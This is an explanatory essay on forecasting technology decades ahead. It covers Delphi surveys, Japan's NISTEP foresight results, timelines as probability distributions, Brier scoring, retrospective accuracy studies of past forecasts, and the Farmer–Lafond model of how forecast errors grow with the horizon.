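# Forecasting technology decades ahead, and how uncertain dates should affect priorities

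## What does a forecast of technology decades ahead claim?

Technology forecasting is the practice of predicting which machines, materials and techniques people will develop, when, how well they will work and how fast their use will spread. *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (US National Research Council, 2010) defines it similarly and says the modern discipline arguably began in 1945. That year, a group under Theodore von Karman surveyed the technology of the war for the US Army Air Forces and suggested what research should follow. The RAND Corporation, which began as an adviser to the Air Force, then developed the Delphi method. Experts answer a questionnaire anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and may revise their own, repeating the process until the answers settle. In *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, Gordon and Helmer (1964) used the method to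 ask which scientific breakthroughs were both urgently needed and feasible within 50 years. Companies took up forecasting in the 1960s and 1970s, and Japan has run a national survey about every five years since 1971.

The forecast horizon is the number of years between making a forecast and the date it is about. *Long-range forecasting*, an entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for people interested in doing good effectively, notes that there is no agreed point at which a forecast becomes long-range, though some writers use ten years. Forecasting 30 to 40 years ahead is much harder. Time's essay *The Futurists* (1966) describes forecasters whose favourite target was the year 2000, then 34 years away, as 2060 is from 2026. They conceded that they could not predict the timing or nature of basic breakthroughs such as atomic fission.

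### What, whether and when

A forecast of the form "X will exist by 2060" contains a description of X, a claim that somebody will eventually build it, and a claim about how soon.

A forecast's description of a technology can be too vague to check. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, reviewed old forecasts for Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation that wanted to know how far to trust its own. One forecast from 1964 predicted a central data storage facility "with wide access" between 1971 and 1991. The decade in which it came true depends on whether wide access means access for thousands of people or for millions or billions. Another forecast from 1964 predicted "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, and it is unclear whether a program that plays excellent chess and does nothing else should count. By contrast, anyone with the measurements can check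 a 1972 forecast that the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air would reach 380 parts per million by 2000.

Even a precisely worded forecast may be hard to check decades later, because the statistics change as well as the technology. A 1967 forecast gave the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000, but the researchers who checked it found two sources that disagreed, one of which counted people from age 15.

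People often confuse whether a technology will ever exist with when it will. The "chance of ever" is the probability that someone develops the technology at all. "Conditional timing" is the probability of each possible date, assuming someone does. *The 11th Science and Technology Foresight* (2019), a survey by Japan's National Institute of Science and Technology Policy (NISTEP), is unusual in letting experts express both kinds of doubt. The institute put 702 topics to experts in two rounds, and 5,352 of them answered the second. They could choose a five-year band up to 2050, "2051 or later", "will not be realised" or "don't know".

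Two results from NISTEP's *第11回科学技術予測調査 デルファイ調査結果速報* (2019), the preliminary report on space, earth and basic science, show why the "never" and "don't know" answers matter. The published date for a technology that predicts earthquakes of magnitude 8 or more is 2034, but 27 percent of the 106 respondents said it would never come and another 22 percent said they did not know, so barely half gave any date. The date for an established and tested theory of quantum gravity is 2043, and only 2 percent said never, although 47 percent did not know. Earthquake prediction has the earlier date, but the experts' answers also make it the more likely of the two never to arrive, which the dates alone don't show.

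### Prototype, product and effects

In a forecast that X will exist by some date, "exist" is as ambiguous as X. *How long does innovation and commercialisation in the energy sectors take?* (Gross, Hanna and colleagues, 2018) gives the dates for solar power. Researchers established the photovoltaic effect, in selenium, in the late 1870s. Bell Laboratories made a practical silicon cell in 1954, and a year later its panels were powering telephone lines in Georgia. Commercial units feeding a national grid came 37 years after the 1954 cell. A 1920 forecast that solar power would exist by 1960 would have been right if it meant a practical cell, but wrong if it meant commercial power for a national grid.

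Gross and colleagues followed 13 technologies, from the car to the LED light, through this sequence. They dated invention to the first laboratory test of a prototype, and market introduction to the first commercial sale or, for electricity, the first commercial supply to the grid. They dated wide use to when the number of units in service (or the installed capacity) reached 20 percent of its peak, or of its latest level if it was still growing. They acknowledge that this threshold is a judgment, and other writers have used anything from 1 to 50 percent. By their definitions, the median time from invention to market was 18 years, as was the median time from market to wide use.

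Experts expect shorter gaps than those. NISTEP asked them for one date when a technology would work, in the sense that its development looked assured at the laboratory stage, and another when it would be available in Japan as a product or service. Among the hundred topics in space, earth and basic science, the longest gap between the two dates was five years. For a permanent crewed base on the Moon or Mars, the experts expected the technology by 2035 and the base in use by 2040. These stages do not exactly match those of Gross and colleagues, and some of the topics are scientific instruments that need no mass market. But even the longest gap is much shorter than the historical median of 18 years, which suggests that the experts gave more thought to laboratory development than to the steps that follow it.

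The date when a technology affects society is separate from the dates when it is first demonstrated and when it becomes widely used. Most products affect society only once they are widely used. Solar panels, for example, cut emissions only when there are many of them and they displace something dirtier. But nuclear weapons changed relations between states within a few years of the first test, without ever becoming a widely used product. So someone who predicts that X will exist by 2060 may mean that it will have been demonstrated, that it will have a market, or that it will have changed the world, and these can have very different probabilities.

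### A range of dates

Once the event is clear, a forecast of when it will happen should usually be a probability distribution rather than a single year. A probability distribution spreads the total probability over the possible dates. A person's timeline for a technology is their distribution over the dates when it might arrive. People usually write it cumulatively, as the chance that the technology will have arrived by 2030, by 2040 and so on.

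Suppose a forecaster in 2026 assumes for now that someone will develop a particular technology. She gives a 10 percent chance that it arrives by 2034, 50 percent by 2050 and 90 percent by 2098. The 50 percent date, 2050, is her median. Her 80 percent interval runs from 2034 to 2098, with a 10 percent chance that the technology arrives earlier and a 10 percent chance that it arrives later.

The interval is lopsided, reaching 16 years before the median and 48 years after. Forecasts of arrival dates typically have this long right tail, partly because a technology that does not exist yet cannot arrive before today but could arrive very late. Development also usually runs through several steps, and a delay in one tends to delay the whole project. People who are unsure how long such a project will take are often unsure by a factor, thinking it might take a third of the expected time or three times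 as much. In the example, the median wait is 24 years, and the interval runs from a third of that, 8 years, to three times that, 72 years.

If the logarithm of her waiting time follows a bell curve, these numbers determine the rest of the distribution. The chance of arrival by 2060 is about 66 percent. The mean date is about 2061, eleven years later than the median, because a small chance of very late dates pulls it up. These figures all assume that someone will eventually develop the technology. If she puts the chance of that at 75 percent, her probability that X will exist by 2060 is 0.75 × 0.66, or just under 50 percent.

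The historical cases have the same shape. Across the 13 technologies studied by Gross and colleagues, the median time from invention to wide use was 32 years. The shortest was 20 years (the LCD television) and the longest was 69 (the car), so the range extends 12 years below the median and 37 above it. The sample is small, and it shows variation between technologies rather than the possible futures of a single one. More importantly, it includes only technologies that succeeded. It can therefore help estimate how long a successful technology takes, but not the chance that a technology ever succeeds. It probably also understates the tail, since an invention that was still not widely used after 80 years would have been left out. The International Energy Agency's forecasts for new energy technologies have an even wider range. Axios' *The long road to clean energy innovation* (2020) reports them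 as 18 years to more than 100 from first prototype to only 1 percent of the market in the first country to reach that share.

### Marking a forecast

A forecast that gives a probability cannot be simply right or wrong. An event given a 70 percent chance should fail to happen about three times in ten. But one can check a set of forecasts for calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. Of all the events to which a well-calibrated forecaster gives an 80 percent chance, about 80 percent happen. Likewise, if she gives 80 percent intervals for when technologies will arrive, about 80 percent of them should contain the actual date.

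Calibration is only one part of forecasting skill. Muehlhauser gives the example of a person who assigns 50 percent to heads on a fair coin, and who will be very well calibrated without knowing anything useful. The Brier score measures more than calibration. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. Here are two invented forecasters, A and B, on the same five questions.

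| Question | Happened? | A's probability | A's squared error | B's probability | B's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 80% | 0.04 | 90% | 0.01 |
| 2 | Yes | 80% | 0.04 | 90% | 0.01 |
| 3 | Yes | 80% | 0.04 | 70% | 0.09 |
| 4 | Yes | 80% | 0.04 | 90% | 0.01 |
| 5 | No | 80% | 0.64 | 40% | 0.16 |
| Brier score | | | 0.16 | | 0.056 |

A said 80 percent five times and four of the five events happened, so A's calibration is exact. B has the better score because B judged the fifth event less likely than the others. Somebody who answered 50 percent to everything would score 0.25, and somebody who was certain of all five would score 0.20, all of it from the one event that didn't happen. Because the errors are squared, a forecaster gets the best score on average by stating the probability she really believes, and she gains nothing by overstating or understating her confidence.

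Five questions are too few to judge a forecaster. If five independent events each have an 80 percent chance, exactly four of them will happen only about 41 percent of the time. Judging a forecaster takes a long list of forecasts, and for horizons of 30 years it also takes 30 years. A timeline partly avoids this wait because it contains many forecasts, some of which fall due early. The forecaster above gave a 10 percent chance of arrival by 2034, and anyone can score that in 2034. Most old forecasts can't be scored this way, because Muehlhauser found that long-range forecasters seldom put a number on their confidence. Without that number, a record of 50 percent correct is hard to interpret, since it would suggest overconfidence in people who were 90 percent sure but good calibration in people who were 50 percent sure.

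### Choosing without a date

People make decisions that depend on technology decades ahead, whether or not anyone forecasts it. Governments choose research fields whose results they expect decades later. *重要技術領域の設定に基づく研究支援* (2025), a set of slides from Japan's science ministry (文部科学省), lists the newest national survey among the studies that help to identify the country's priority technologies. That survey covers 836 topics and looks ahead to 2055. Armed forces were the first customers for technology forecasting because a weapons programme begun today has to suit the opponents of a later generation. Individuals also choose careers. University College Cork's *how long does energy innovation take* addresses a reader who has decided to spend a working life on a new energy technology. Some of the university's energy engineering students guessed that such a technology would take eight to ten years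 to reach 20 percent of its market, but the shortest case in Gross and colleagues' sample took 20 years.

Researchers and ministries can't avoid making an assumption about dates by declining to state one. Suppose a researcher takes up an approach with a lead time of 25 years, meaning that the work will be of use 25 years after it starts. If the work is meant to be ready before some technology arrives, she is betting that the technology will not arrive before the 2050s, whether or not she says so. A ministry that refuses to guess and repeats last year's budget keeps whatever guesses went into it. It is reasonable to look for work that would be worth doing almost whenever the technology arrives, and such work sometimes exists, but recognizing it requires some idea of the range of possible dates.

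People usually compare such bets by expected value, which is calculated by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. A project that has a 10 percent chance of producing something worth $500 million, and otherwise produces nothing, has an expected value of $50 million before costs.

This also changes how we should judge a forecast. The National Research Council's committee argued that a forecast succeeds if the decisions people base on it turn out better than they would have without it, and that accuracy is the wrong test because nobody can know it beforehand. A very wide range of dates can therefore succeed where a confident single date would fail badly, if it stops someone from staking everything on one year. Three questions remain: how good forecasts made 30 or 40 years ahead are, how to divide the remaining uncertainty between what people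 will develop and when, and what someone should do who has to choose now without knowing the date.

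## How accurate have forecasts made 20 to 40 years ahead been?

A few researchers have checked old forecasts after their dates had passed and counted how many came true. For technology forecasts made more than ten years ahead, the share that came true ranges from 14 to 76 percent. Much of that spread probably comes from differences in which forecasts the researchers picked and what they counted as a success.

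### One hundred innovations for the year 2000

The most famous long-range technology forecasts are in *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener that put together five years of work at the Hudson Institute, a research organisation. It lists a hundred technical innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century, 33 years ahead. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, found that fewer than half had arrived in time.

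*Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (Muehlhauser, 2016) describes how Albright assessed the forecasts. Eight judges with backgrounds in industry and universities independently rated each one on a five-point scale. Ratings of 1 and 2 were for remarkable and good predictions that had come true, 3 meant "not yet", and 4 and 5 meant the forecasters had been wrong or badly wrong. Albright counted a forecast as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower, and about 45 percent were. The best-rated forecasts included pervasive business use of computers and satellite broadcasts direct to people's homes. The worst-rated included human hibernation, ground-based defence against ballistic missiles, and mining with nuclear explosives.

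Albright also sorted the forecasts into nine fields. About 80 percent were correct in computing and communication, compared with about 50 percent or less in each of the other eight, which included health, materials, aerospace and defence. He attributes this difference to steady trends in the cost and power of computers, which were already visible in 1967.

Kahn and Wiener wrote that for each of their first hundred innovations one could find a responsible opinion that it was very likely before 2000, and that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 percent of those opinions. They described a second list of 25 "less likely" innovations as even-money bets, give or take a factor of five, which means probabilities between 17 and 83 percent. Each of the first hundred should therefore have had a better than 83 percent chance. Muehlhauser concludes that they were hugely overconfident, though he notes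 that they also denied in the book that they were trying to predict any particular aspect of the future. If they meant 83 percent for every item, and 45 percent came true, their Brier score was about 0.39, worse than the 0.25 for always answering 50 percent.

### Weapons for 2020

Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, report a much better record. They worked at the US Army Research Laboratory and looked for publications from the 1990s that described warfare in 2020. They discarded those that were too vague or were about a different date, which left five: a magazine article, a think-tank report, a book on military technology, the findings of an Army study project, and a thriller by an Army intelligence officer. From these they took 81 statements, such as that tank munitions would be laser-guided and that swarms of armed drones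 would be able to destroy many ground targets.

Ten senior Army scientists judged the statements. Each judged only those in fields they knew, and every statement had at least four judges. A statement counted as entirely true if a finished system had passed its tests, was on sale, or was in use, even experimentally, in any technologically developed country. Judges could also give partial credit. Where they disagreed, Kott and Perconti took the prevailing view and gave extra weight to the judges who knew the field best. The average score was 0.76.

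By two more generous measures, 81 percent of the statements were at least half right, and 89 percent pointed to a line of research that was still active and had made significant progress. The second measure is a weak test, since a technology can remain promising for fifty years without arriving.

Forecasts about information technologies were much more accurate than forecasts about physical systems. Sensing and information collection scored 0.95 and cyber and electronic warfare 0.94, but weapons fired at a visible target scored 0.50. The 38 statements about information technologies averaged 0.87, and the 43 about weapons, protection and vehicles averaged 0.65. A difference that large would arise by chance less than 1 percent of the time if half-right statements count as successes, and 3.5 percent of the time if they don't.

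Kott (2019), in *The Future of War Technology Whispers to Us From the Past*, argued from these results that armed forces should rely on disciplined forecasting when they choose development programmes. Kott and Perconti (2025), in *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?*, repeated the finding for NATO, giving the accuracy as "76% or better", depending on how one defines an accurate forecast. But the forecasts they scored came mostly from commentators who had no programme to fund. Kott's own example of a failure is the Future Combat System, an Army programme that began, he writes, when its technology was decades away. *On Optimism About New Military Technologies*, an article in a security journal, lists reasons such programmes start anyway, which include the planning fallacy (the habit of underestimating how long one's own projects will take), rivalry between the services, and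 managers who overstate prospects to win resources. The forecasts used to set military budgets may therefore be less accurate than those in the sample.

For comparison, Kott and Perconti cite one of the few other records of forecasts made 30 years ahead. In 1981 researchers drew up 18 scenarios for mental health care and predicted that nine would happen and nine would not. By 2011, 13 of the 18 predictions (72 percent) had proved right. Someone tossing a coin would get at least 13 right about 5 percent of the time.

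### Getting the date right

Kott and Perconti's judges asked only whether a technology existed by 2020, so one that arrived in 2001 counted the same as one that arrived in 2019. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) applied a stricter test to about 300 forecasts, counting one as successful only if the event happened within 30 percent of the forecast horizon on either side of the forecast date. For example, a forecast made in 1990 for 2000 succeeded if the event happened between 1997 and 2003.

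By this rule, 38 to 39 percent of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14 percent of longer ones. As Kott and Perconti point out, the study removed forecasts with horizons above 20 years as outliers. The 14 percent therefore covers horizons of 11 to 20 years and doesn't show how accurate 30-year forecasts are, though people sometimes quote it as the success rate of long-range forecasting in general. Fye and colleagues tested nine attributes of the forecasts and found that only the horizon and the forecasting method had a statistically significant effect. They concluded that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen and quantitative methods at predicting when. Forecasts about computers and robotics were again more accurate than the rest.

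Open Philanthropy then paid for a follow-up on longer horizons and other subjects. For *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, Mullins (2018) and her team took 761 usable forecasts from 16 documents, including Kahn and Wiener's *The Year 2000* and Gordon and Helmer's 1964 survey, and could establish the outcomes of 435. Using the same 30 percent rule, they found that 37 percent of the 128 technology forecasts succeeded, compared with 41 percent in demographics and 18 percent in economics. Of the 32 forecasts they checked from *The Year 2000*, 12 succeeded.

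Forecasts more than 20 years ahead did as well as 10-year forecasts, but on an easier test. The rule allows an error of three years either way on a 10-year forecast and nine years either way on a 30-year one. Mullins calculated how often a random guess would succeed, assuming that the event was equally likely to fall in any of 59 years. For a 30-year forecast, the permitted window is 19 years long, counting the forecast year itself, so a guess would succeed 32 percent of the time (19 divided by 59). The table compares her success rates, which leave out 12 extreme misses, with the rates for guessing.

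| Horizon | Forecasts | Succeeded | Random guess would succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 47 | 34% | 12% |
| 11–20 years | 124 | 34% | 13–22% |
| More than 20 years | 252 | 37% | 23–38% |

On these figures, forecasters did much better than guessing at ten years but only slightly better beyond 20. The comparison is rough, and Muehlhauser does not find this model of guessing convincing. One problem is that it assumes the event will happen within the 59 years. Many of the forecast events never happened, so a real guesser would have done worse than the table suggests.

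Two of Mullins's other conclusions are weaker than they look. She reports that every forecasting method beat guessing, but she tested only whether each method was significantly worse than guessing. Expert opinion passed that test even though it scored 17 percent, below the 21 percent she calculated for guessing over all horizons. Nearly all of the expert forecasts came from Gordon and Helmer's survey, so they may reveal little about experts in general. Mullins also reports that forecasts were early about as often as they were late, but only 236 of the 423 forecasts in that analysis had an arrival date to compare with the prediction. The error in years can't be measured for forecasts of things that still haven't happened, and these include the most over-optimistic ones.

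### Forecasts with probabilities attached

*Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) used old forecasts stated as numerical probabilities, which the other studies lacked. In 1988 and 1997, Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies expert judgment, asked small groups of forecasters (13 and then 34) how likely certain events were within 5, 10 and 25 years. He asked both groups which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers and back the claim with a test, and asked the 1997 group also where borders would change or regions secede. The last forecast period ended in 2022.

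The study also had two baselines for comparison. Over 25 years, 5 of the 42 proliferation questions resolved as yes. Giving every question a zero chance requires no knowledge, yet it would have earned a seemingly impressive Brier score of 0.12. Predicting the true average rate for every country would have scored slightly better, about 0.10, but nobody could have known that rate beforehand. Proliferation specialists beat both baselines by wide margins at 10 and 25 years. Their average score over all three horizons was 0.034, against 0.057 for the other forecasters.

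Specialists were no better than the others at forecasting borders. They scored 0.097 and the others 0.092, a difference chance could easily explain, though both groups beat the average-rate baseline. Errors on borders grew with the horizon about two and a half times as fast as errors on proliferation. Forecasts on both subjects were well calibrated, with stated probabilities typically differing from actual frequencies by about five percentage points, averaged over the three horizons.

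Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that the samples were tiny, that the forecasters worked quickly, and that the scale had no steps between 0 and 10 percent, so 65 percent of all answers were zero. A follow-up, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, measures the chance that a forecaster gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen country that acquired nuclear weapons than to a randomly chosen country that did not. For 25-year forecasts, this was 0.97 for specialists and 0.89 for generalists. The follow-up suggests that scores this high reflect some mixture of easy questions and unusually gifted forecasters. The questions also concerned who would acquire a technology that dates from 1945, so answering them well did not require foreseeing an invention.

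### Science fiction writers and futurists

Two 2022 reviews of famous forecasters reached nearly opposite conclusions. Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, had argued that advanced AI could make this century the most important in history, and critics had replied that people are bad at predicting the distant future. Karnofsky responded in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* by assessing the predictions of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He chose them because people call them the "Big Three" of science fiction and because they were famous for their stories rather than for successful predictions.

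Arb Research, a small research firm, collected about a third of the three writers' non-fiction, extracted the predictions and had contractors score them. Most predictions had no date, so Arb usually gave them the average horizon of the same writer's dated ones. It also rated each prediction's difficulty from 1 (already generally known) to 5 (prescient, with no trend to go on). The table covers predictions at least 30 years ahead. Karnofsky left ambiguous cases out of his percentages, and the fourth and fifth columns show how much the results depend on how those cases are counted.

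| Writer | Correct / incorrect | Ambiguous | Correct, ambiguous left out | Correct, ambiguous counted as wrong | Difficulty 4 or 5: correct / incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 / 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% | 10 / 11 |
| Clarke | 129 / 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% | 14 / 10 |
| Heinlein | 19 / 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% | 1 / 16 |

Asimov expected in 1964 that by 2014 only unmanned craft would have landed on Mars, and that people would read documents on the screens of their phones. He also expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road. Karnofsky judged Asimov impressive, Clarke solid and Heinlein poor, and the three together mediocre but far from clueless.

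The programmer Dan Luu evaluated futurists from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and found that all of them had poor records. Ray Kurzweil, who forecasts exponential progress in almost everything, was right 7 percent of the time, the physicist Michio Kaku 3 percent, and Patrick Dixon 10 percent. Others, such as Alvin Toffler, were mostly too vague to score. For contrast, Luu added some forecasters with better records, chosen from memory, and acknowledged that this could bias the comparison. The software engineer Steve Yegge scored 50 percent, and the economist Bryan Caplan scored 100 percent, mainly by betting against other people's rash predictions.

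Karnofsky's and Luu's reviews differ partly because they cover different forecasters. Arb scored all three writers by the same rules, yet Clarke got 14 of 24 difficult predictions right and Heinlein got 1 of 17. Luu's grades range from 3 to 100 percent. If Karnofsky had reviewed only Heinlein, or Luu only Yegge, each might have reached a conclusion similar to the other's.

Differences in scoring explain much of the remaining gap. Counting ambiguous predictions as wrong lowers each of the three writers' scores by less than ten points, far too little to bring 45 percent down to 7. But graders also differ in how generously they read predictions, and this can matter a lot, as it did for Kurzweil. He claimed an accuracy of 86 percent. An article that repeated the claim cited a Wikipedia list of his predictions, and Luu graded that list as it stood at the time and found 7 percent of the predictions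 correct. Karnofsky cites two other assessments, of predictions Kurzweil made in 1999. For 2009, true and "weakly true" predictions were about as numerous as false and "weakly false" ones. For 2019, the false and weakly false predictions outnumbered the others by almost three to one. Karnofsky calls this record somewhere between "mediocre" and "fine".

Karnofsky and Luu also judge forecasts for different purposes. Karnofsky wants to know whether a thoughtful person's surprising predictions have a reasonable chance of coming true, because even a 50 percent chance would justify taking a prediction about AI seriously. He did not ask Arb to record how confident the writers were, and he treats overconfidence as a separate fault. Luu was reading predictions by people who choose their work according to the problems they expect in 10 to 50 years, and he wanted to know whose methods deserved trust.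 A record of 45 percent correct could therefore be good enough for Karnofsky's purpose but not for Luu's.

### Why these records teach so little

Muehlhauser looked at most of the studies above for his 2019 review and decided that it was hard to learn much of value from them. Muehlhauser gives seven reasons:

1. Forecasters often word their forecasts too vaguely for anyone to judge.
2. Even a precise forecast can be hard to check.
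3. Forecasters seldom state how confident they are.
4. There is usually no baseline, such as a simple extrapolation or a poll of educated people at the time, to show how hard the forecasts were.
5. Forecasters had weak or unclear incentives to be accurate. As far as he could tell, nobody involved in even the most prominent studies went back to check.
6. Very few studies have a design that can show why some forecasts did better than others.
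7. Past forecasts may differ too much, in subject and method, from the ones that people want to rely on now.

The first problem is that some forecasts are ambiguous. One from 1964 reads, "Reliable weather forecasts will be in use between 1972 and 1988," but gives no standard of reliability, so a judge could defend calling it right or wrong. Another from the same year was that "general immunization" against bacterial and viral diseases would be available in 2000. That could mean a universal vaccine, one vaccine against several diseases, or wide delivery of ordinary vaccines. Mullins noted that vaccines against individual diseases had been around since the early 1900s, and her team assumed that it was probably misreading the forecast.

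The same 1964 survey also predicted that soldiers would carry a lightweight rocket weapon by 1984. They had carried one, the bazooka, since 1942. A judge who asks only whether such a weapon existed by 1984 would mark the forecast correct, while one who applies the 30 percent rule would mark it wrong by 42 years.

### Testing the 76 and 80 percent figures

The forecasts behind Kott and Perconti's 76 percent figure had no stated probabilities. Some sources said that a technology might become available if research went well, but Kott and Perconti rewrote such statements as assertions that it would be available by 2020. They acknowledge that they had to ignore one author's extensive discussion of uncertainty. This may be unfair to the forecasters, who get no credit for doubting the items that failed. It also means that readers cannot tell from the 76 percent whether the forecasters knew which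 of their forecasts to doubt.

The missing baseline is probably the more serious gap. The list's statement that computers will be widely used on the battlefield would have surprised few officers in the late 1990s. The list also includes a vehicle that manoeuvres within folds of the earth without touching the ground. If half the statements were safe enough to come true 95 percent of the time, the other half would need a success rate of only 57 percent to bring the average to 76. The real mix is unknown, because nobody asked informed people in the 1990s how likely each item seemed.

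The list also contains contradictory forecasts on some subjects. One source predicts an electromagnetic gun on an aircraft, and another predicts that no ground or air platform will have one. The average is therefore of little help when experts disagree, which is when a forecast would be most useful.

Albright's 80 percent for computing has the same gaps, and it is also the highest of nine results. If someone divides a hundred forecasts into nine fields, one field will have the highest score by chance even if all are equally predictable. The result is more believable because Fye and colleagues and Kott and Perconti found a similar advantage for information technology in other collections of forecasts, with other judges. But without baselines, we can't rule out that people simply make safer predictions about computers. If they do, a bold forecast about computing may be less reliable than the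 field's record suggests.

### What the records still support

Under fairly demanding rules, specific technology forecasts about 30 years ahead have scored between 35 and 47 percent. Albright's judges accepted about 45 percent. Arb's scorers gave Asimov 44 percent and Clarke 47, or 35 and 40 if ambiguous predictions count as wrong. Mullins's figure for technology, which includes some shorter horizons, is 37 percent. The higher score for military technology came from a test that required only an experimental system somewhere in the world, and the very low scores went to futurists who specialised in bold claims. With nothing else to go on, around 40 percent seems a reasonable starting estimate of the chance that an unqualified forecast by a serious writer will prove correct. The estimate should be higher for a modest claim about information technology and lower for a spectacular claim.

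That is poor accuracy for a plan that depends on the forecast being right, but it is much better than nothing, because someone in 1967 could have imagined very many things existing by 2000, and most of them don't exist. Tetlock and colleagues give the strongest evidence that people can forecast with some skill 25 years ahead, because their study used stated probabilities and proper baselines. However, it covers two political subjects, and specialists had an advantage in only one of them.

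Better records of long-range accuracy will take a long time to build. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) collected probabilities for short- and long-run threats to humanity from specialists and from "superforecasters", generalists with excellent records on short-range questions. The specialists were more pessimistic, especially about AI in the long run, and four months of discussion barely changed either group's forecasts. The long-run forecasts cannot be checked for decades.

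Kott and Perconti did not count technologies that nobody forecast, so a forecaster could score 100 percent by their measure and still have missed an important one. They call this omission a more profound limitation than any problem with their judges. They write that a country that fails to foresee an important weapon may face a catastrophic surprise from an enemy that has it.

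## Why do forecasts get so much worse over decades?

Technology forecasts would get worse over longer periods even if every trend held. If a product's price keeps falling at the same average rate as it has for decades, a forecaster who extends the trend will be slightly wrong about next year's price and may be badly wrong about the price in 35 years. Forecasts also go wrong because trends speed up or slow down, finished technologies wait for money or for other technologies, and much of what will matter in 35 years depends on discoveries nobody has made yet.

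### Errors that add up

In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) worked out how fast forecast errors grow when a trend holds. In their model, the logarithm of a technology's cost follows a random walk with drift. Each year it changes by a fixed amount (the drift) plus a random shock. Each change starts from the previous year's cost, and nothing pulls the cost back to the old trend line, so the shocks accumulate.

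A forecaster who extends the trend doesn't know the shocks still to come, and she has only an estimate of the drift, taken from a limited number of past years. Her typical error in the logarithm of cost is

s × √(h + h²/m)

where s is the typical size of a yearly shock, h is the forecast horizon and m is the number of years of past data. The h under the root comes from future shocks. These partly cancel, so their combined size grows only with the square root of the number of years. The h²/m comes from the drift. An average of m yearly changes is typically off by s/√m, and the forecaster repeats that mistake in each of the h years. Farmer and Lafond also correct for having to estimate s, which matters little unless m is very small.

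The table uses an invented product whose cost falls by 10 percent a year in log terms, with yearly shocks of 15 percent and 30 years of past data. Its expected cost after 35 years is about 3 percent of today's. The table shows the typical error in forecasts of that cost, first with independent shocks and then with shocks that tend to be followed by others in the same direction. About two in three forecasts should miss by no more than the typical error.

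| Horizon | Error in cost | Error in date | Error in cost, correlated shocks | Error in date, correlated shocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | factor of 1.4 | 4 years | factor of 1.6 | 5 years |
| 10 years | factor of 1.7 | 5 years | factor of 2.1 | 7 years |
| 20 years | factor of 2.4 | 9 years | factor of 3.2 | 12 years |
| 35 years | factor of 3.7 | 13 years | factor of 5.9 | 18 years |

At 35 years the error in the logarithm of the cost is 1.31, so even with independent shocks, the cost could easily be a ninth of today's or less than a hundredth. The logarithm falls by 0.10 a year, so an error of 1.31 in the logarithm means an error of about 13 years in the date. More data would reduce this only up to a point, because even if the forecaster knew the drift exactly, future shocks would still leave an error of about nine years.

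The range behind the single figure of 13 years is lopsided. With 30 years of data, the estimate that the price falls 10 percent a year is typically off by 2.7 percentage points. If the true rate is 12.7 percent, the product reaches the price forecast for year 35 in about 27 years. If it is 7.3 percent, it takes 48 years, 13 longer than forecast. Overestimating the rate therefore shifts the arrival date more than underestimating it by the same amount, which is another reason forecasts of arrival dates have a long right tail.

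When a technology improves fast, it can be easier to predict when it will reach a given cost, even if its cost in a given year is harder to predict. Farmer and Lafond estimate that transistor costs fell by 50 percent a year in log terms, with annual shocks of 24 percent. With 30 years of data, a 35-year forecast of transistor costs would typically be off by a factor of eight, but transistors improve so fast that they would reach the forecast cost only about four years early or late. This may partly explain why Albright found forecasts about computing so much more accurate than the rest.

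### Testing the formula on past costs

Farmer and Lafond collected yearly costs for 66 technologies, including solar modules, industrial chemicals, milk and beer, and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. For each possible starting year in each record, they gave the model only the six most recent costs up to that year and used it to forecast the later costs in the record, up to 20 years ahead. This produced 6,391 forecasts.

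The errors grew with the horizon at about the predicted rate, but the squared errors were roughly twice as large as independent shocks would produce. Farmer and Lafond therefore let each year's change include a fraction of the previous year's shock. With that fraction set to 0.63, the model matched the errors well at almost every horizon. They chose the value to fit these errors, but a single value could easily have failed to fit 20 horizons at once. The last two columns of the table also use 0.63.

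They then used the model to forecast the price of solar modules from 2013, with 33 years of data and almost the same numbers as the invented product. They expected the price to keep falling by about 10 percent a year. Although this is one of the steadiest improvements on record, they still put the chance that the price would be higher in 2030, only 17 years later, at about 5 percent.

The 35-year errors in the table may be too small. The back-tests stop at 20 years, and at the longer horizons costs tended to fall slightly more slowly than forecast, though few of the records were long enough to test this. Farmer and Lafond also chose the 53 technologies by looking at their whole records, so a forecaster partway through a record would not have known that the technology would qualify. Nuclear electricity, for example, was among the 13 they dropped because its costs had risen, and for several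 decades forecasts of nuclear costs in the United States were too low by roughly a factor of three.

Switching to another method of extrapolation improves forecasts little. Wright's law predicts a technology's cost from the total number of units ever made, rather than from the date. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compares its forecasts with ones that assume cost falls at a steady yearly rate. In the vast majority of cases, the two forecasts miss in the same direction by a similar amount, so two that agree are not much better evidence than one.

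All of this concerns technologies that already have a price. A product nobody has built has no past costs from which to estimate the drift or the shocks.

### Trends that break

Some of the 53 technologies changed trend during their records, so the measured errors already reflect some of these breaks. Farmer and Lafond concluded that breaks are neither large enough nor common enough to make forecasting useless. But a break causes a larger error the longer a forecast runs after it. Suppose the invented product's yearly fall in price halves to 5 percent after five years. The product then reaches the price expected in year 35 in year 65 instead. If the yearly fall doubles to 20 percent, it reaches that price in year 20.

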